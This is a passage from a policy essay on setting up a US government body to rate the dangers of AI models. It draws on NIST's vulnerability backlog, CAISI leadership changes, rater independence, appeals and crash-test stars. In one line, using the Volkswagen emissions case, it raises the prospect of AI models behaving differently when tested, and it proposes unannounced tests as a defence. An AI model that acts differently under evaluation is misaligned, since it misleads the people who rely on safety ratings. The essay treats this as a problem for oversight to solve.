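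The assumed 200 hours may also be too few for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

### The vulnerability database that fell behind

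NIST already runs a central scoring service for software flaws, the National Vulnerability Database. A new entry arrives with an identifying number and a short description. NIST's analysts traditionally added a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of flaw and a list of affected products. Security teams around the world use this information to decide what to fix first.

In February 2024 NIST's analysts suddenly slowed down, and thousands of flaws piled up without scores. NIST brought in a contractor and returned to its earlier pace, but by then new flaws were arriving faster. The number published each year rose from about 18,000 in 2020 to about 48,000 in 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, more than in any previous year, but its backlog still grew.

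In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every registered software flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and to flaws in software that is critical or used by the federal government. It moved much of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that registered the flaw had already supplied one. That organisation is often the company that made the software, so many of the scores in the government's database now come from the companies whose software is being scored.

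An AI body would have far fewer models to score, but each would take hundreds of hours, and every major update would require more work. If it fell behind, it would be tempted to publish developers' own ratings in the same way. It should decide in advance which models it will skip and mark them "not rated", because readers could easily mistake a blank for a clean record. It should also clearly separate developers' scores from its own.

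AI is also adding to the database's workload, since models like Mythos find flaws much faster than people do. The same could happen to a body that rates AI if it uses models to search for jailbreaks, because people would still have to confirm the results.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. According to the department's account in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it selected another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

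In the other version, reported by the Washington Post and summarised by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to the company. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

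The two versions are compatible, because the department never said why it changed direction. The Post's explanation seems more likely, since departments don't usually replace a director they have just chosen without a reason. If it is correct, the government could have had a legitimate concern that someone who used to work for one developer, and might still own shares in it, would be judging its competitors. But it could have dealt with this by requiring Burns to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic. Nobody has reported that it offered him that choice.

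Barring anyone with industry experience would also be a problem, because it would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

Fall left after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to CyberScoop but gave no further details, and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the office would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

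Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen. After the Fable order, it is reasonable to want decision-makers to hear from testers, but testers can brief the White House without working for it.

CAISI's stated purpose creates a further conflict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to Mitchell. An office meant to help American AI succeed could find it awkward to rank an American model as the most dangerous in the world. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought the promotion was weakening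 the regulation.

### Ways to protect the rater

A fixed term would give a director some protection, but less than it appears. President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025 despite her four-year term, hours after a weak jobs report that he called rigged without giving evidence. The term did make her removal conspicuous, whereas Burns's could be taken for a change of plan.

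Published methods are probably more useful. The bureau kept its published procedures and release calendar after McEntarfer left, which would make an unexplained change in the figures easier to spot. An AI body could keep dangerous questions secret but likewise announce its tests, formula and release dates in advance, so that an official who withheld a bad result would publicly miss a deadline.

Publication also gives people outside the government a reason to defend the office. In June 2026 Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. That is a good reason to publish, but a rater that reported only on foreign models would soon lose credibility as an independent judge. Four months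 after the letter, Kratsios and Cairncross were to supervise the office's senior staff.

Developers need protection from the rater as well. An appeal could work in three steps:

1. The body sends the developer a draft rating with enough detail to check it.
2. The developer has 10 days to identify errors.
3. If they still disagree, a different team repeats the test with fresh prompts.

Without a strict time limit, a developer could use appeals to keep a bad rating from the public until the next model came out. Congress would also have to decide whether developers could challenge a rating in court. In 2002 an appeals court dismissed tobacco companies' challenge to an EPA report that classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer, because the report by itself had no direct legal consequences. A danger rating might be just as hard to challenge, even if a company lost many customers because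 of it.

Outside review guards against mistakes as well as political pressure. UK AISI could repeat a sample of CAISI's tests, as the two institutes did when they worked together in 2024. The White House can't order a British office to withhold a result, as it can an American one. However, American developers could make the repeat tests difficult by refusing UK AISI access to their models.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) might be the best American reviewer. Its head has a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO could publish a rating or check somebody else's, but it couldn't order a company to withdraw a model.

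Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told the Associated Press that it is unclear what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. Ranking models could be one such role, since a company's internal team can't test competitors' models with the safeguards removed.

### Why crash-test stars have lasted

The government's crash-test programme has run since 1978 under presidents of both parties. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gets new cars from ordinary dealers and, in the frontal test, drives them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour. Sensors in crash-test dummies record the forces on the head, chest and other body parts. The agency uses a formula to estimate the chance of serious injury from these forces, then converts that chance into a star rating.

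NHTSA's frontal crash ratings can only be compared between vehicles of similar weight, because a small car that does well against a wall may still do badly against a lorry. Comparing uplift in biology with uplift in hacking poses a similar problem. NHTSA handles it by telling buyers which comparisons they can't make.

| Condition | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The government can buy one | It can buy the public product, but not the version without safeguards |
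| A stable product | A design usually lasts several years | Models and filters can change within weeks |
| A test others can repeat | The method is public | Some of the tasks have to stay secret |
| A link to real harm | Records of millions of crashes | Very few known attacks |
| Legal basis | A statute, and a label on new cars | None yet in the US |

Showing that ratings track real harm may be the hardest condition to meet. NHTSA can check whether people in five-star cars suffer fewer serious injuries, but no one can check whether models with high uplift lead to more epidemics, and waiting for epidemics to find out would be wrong. An AI rating would have to rest on how well the tests predict success at harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

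Even products much simpler than AI models can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. University researchers helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI body would need an equivalent to these road tests, such as unannounced tests through ordinary accounts.

The crash-test programme has also been slow to change. NHTSA proposed a major overhaul in 2015 but did not finalise its updates until 2024. The old tests remained useful because cars changed slowly, but AI models would go through several generations in nine years, leaving the tests out of date. A law should therefore set the purpose of the scale, the dangers it covers and the duty to publish, and leave the tests to technical staff who can revise them every year.

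Some of this could start before Congress acts. The government can already buy the public version of each leading product, run the same attacks on all of them and publish how well their safeguards resist them.
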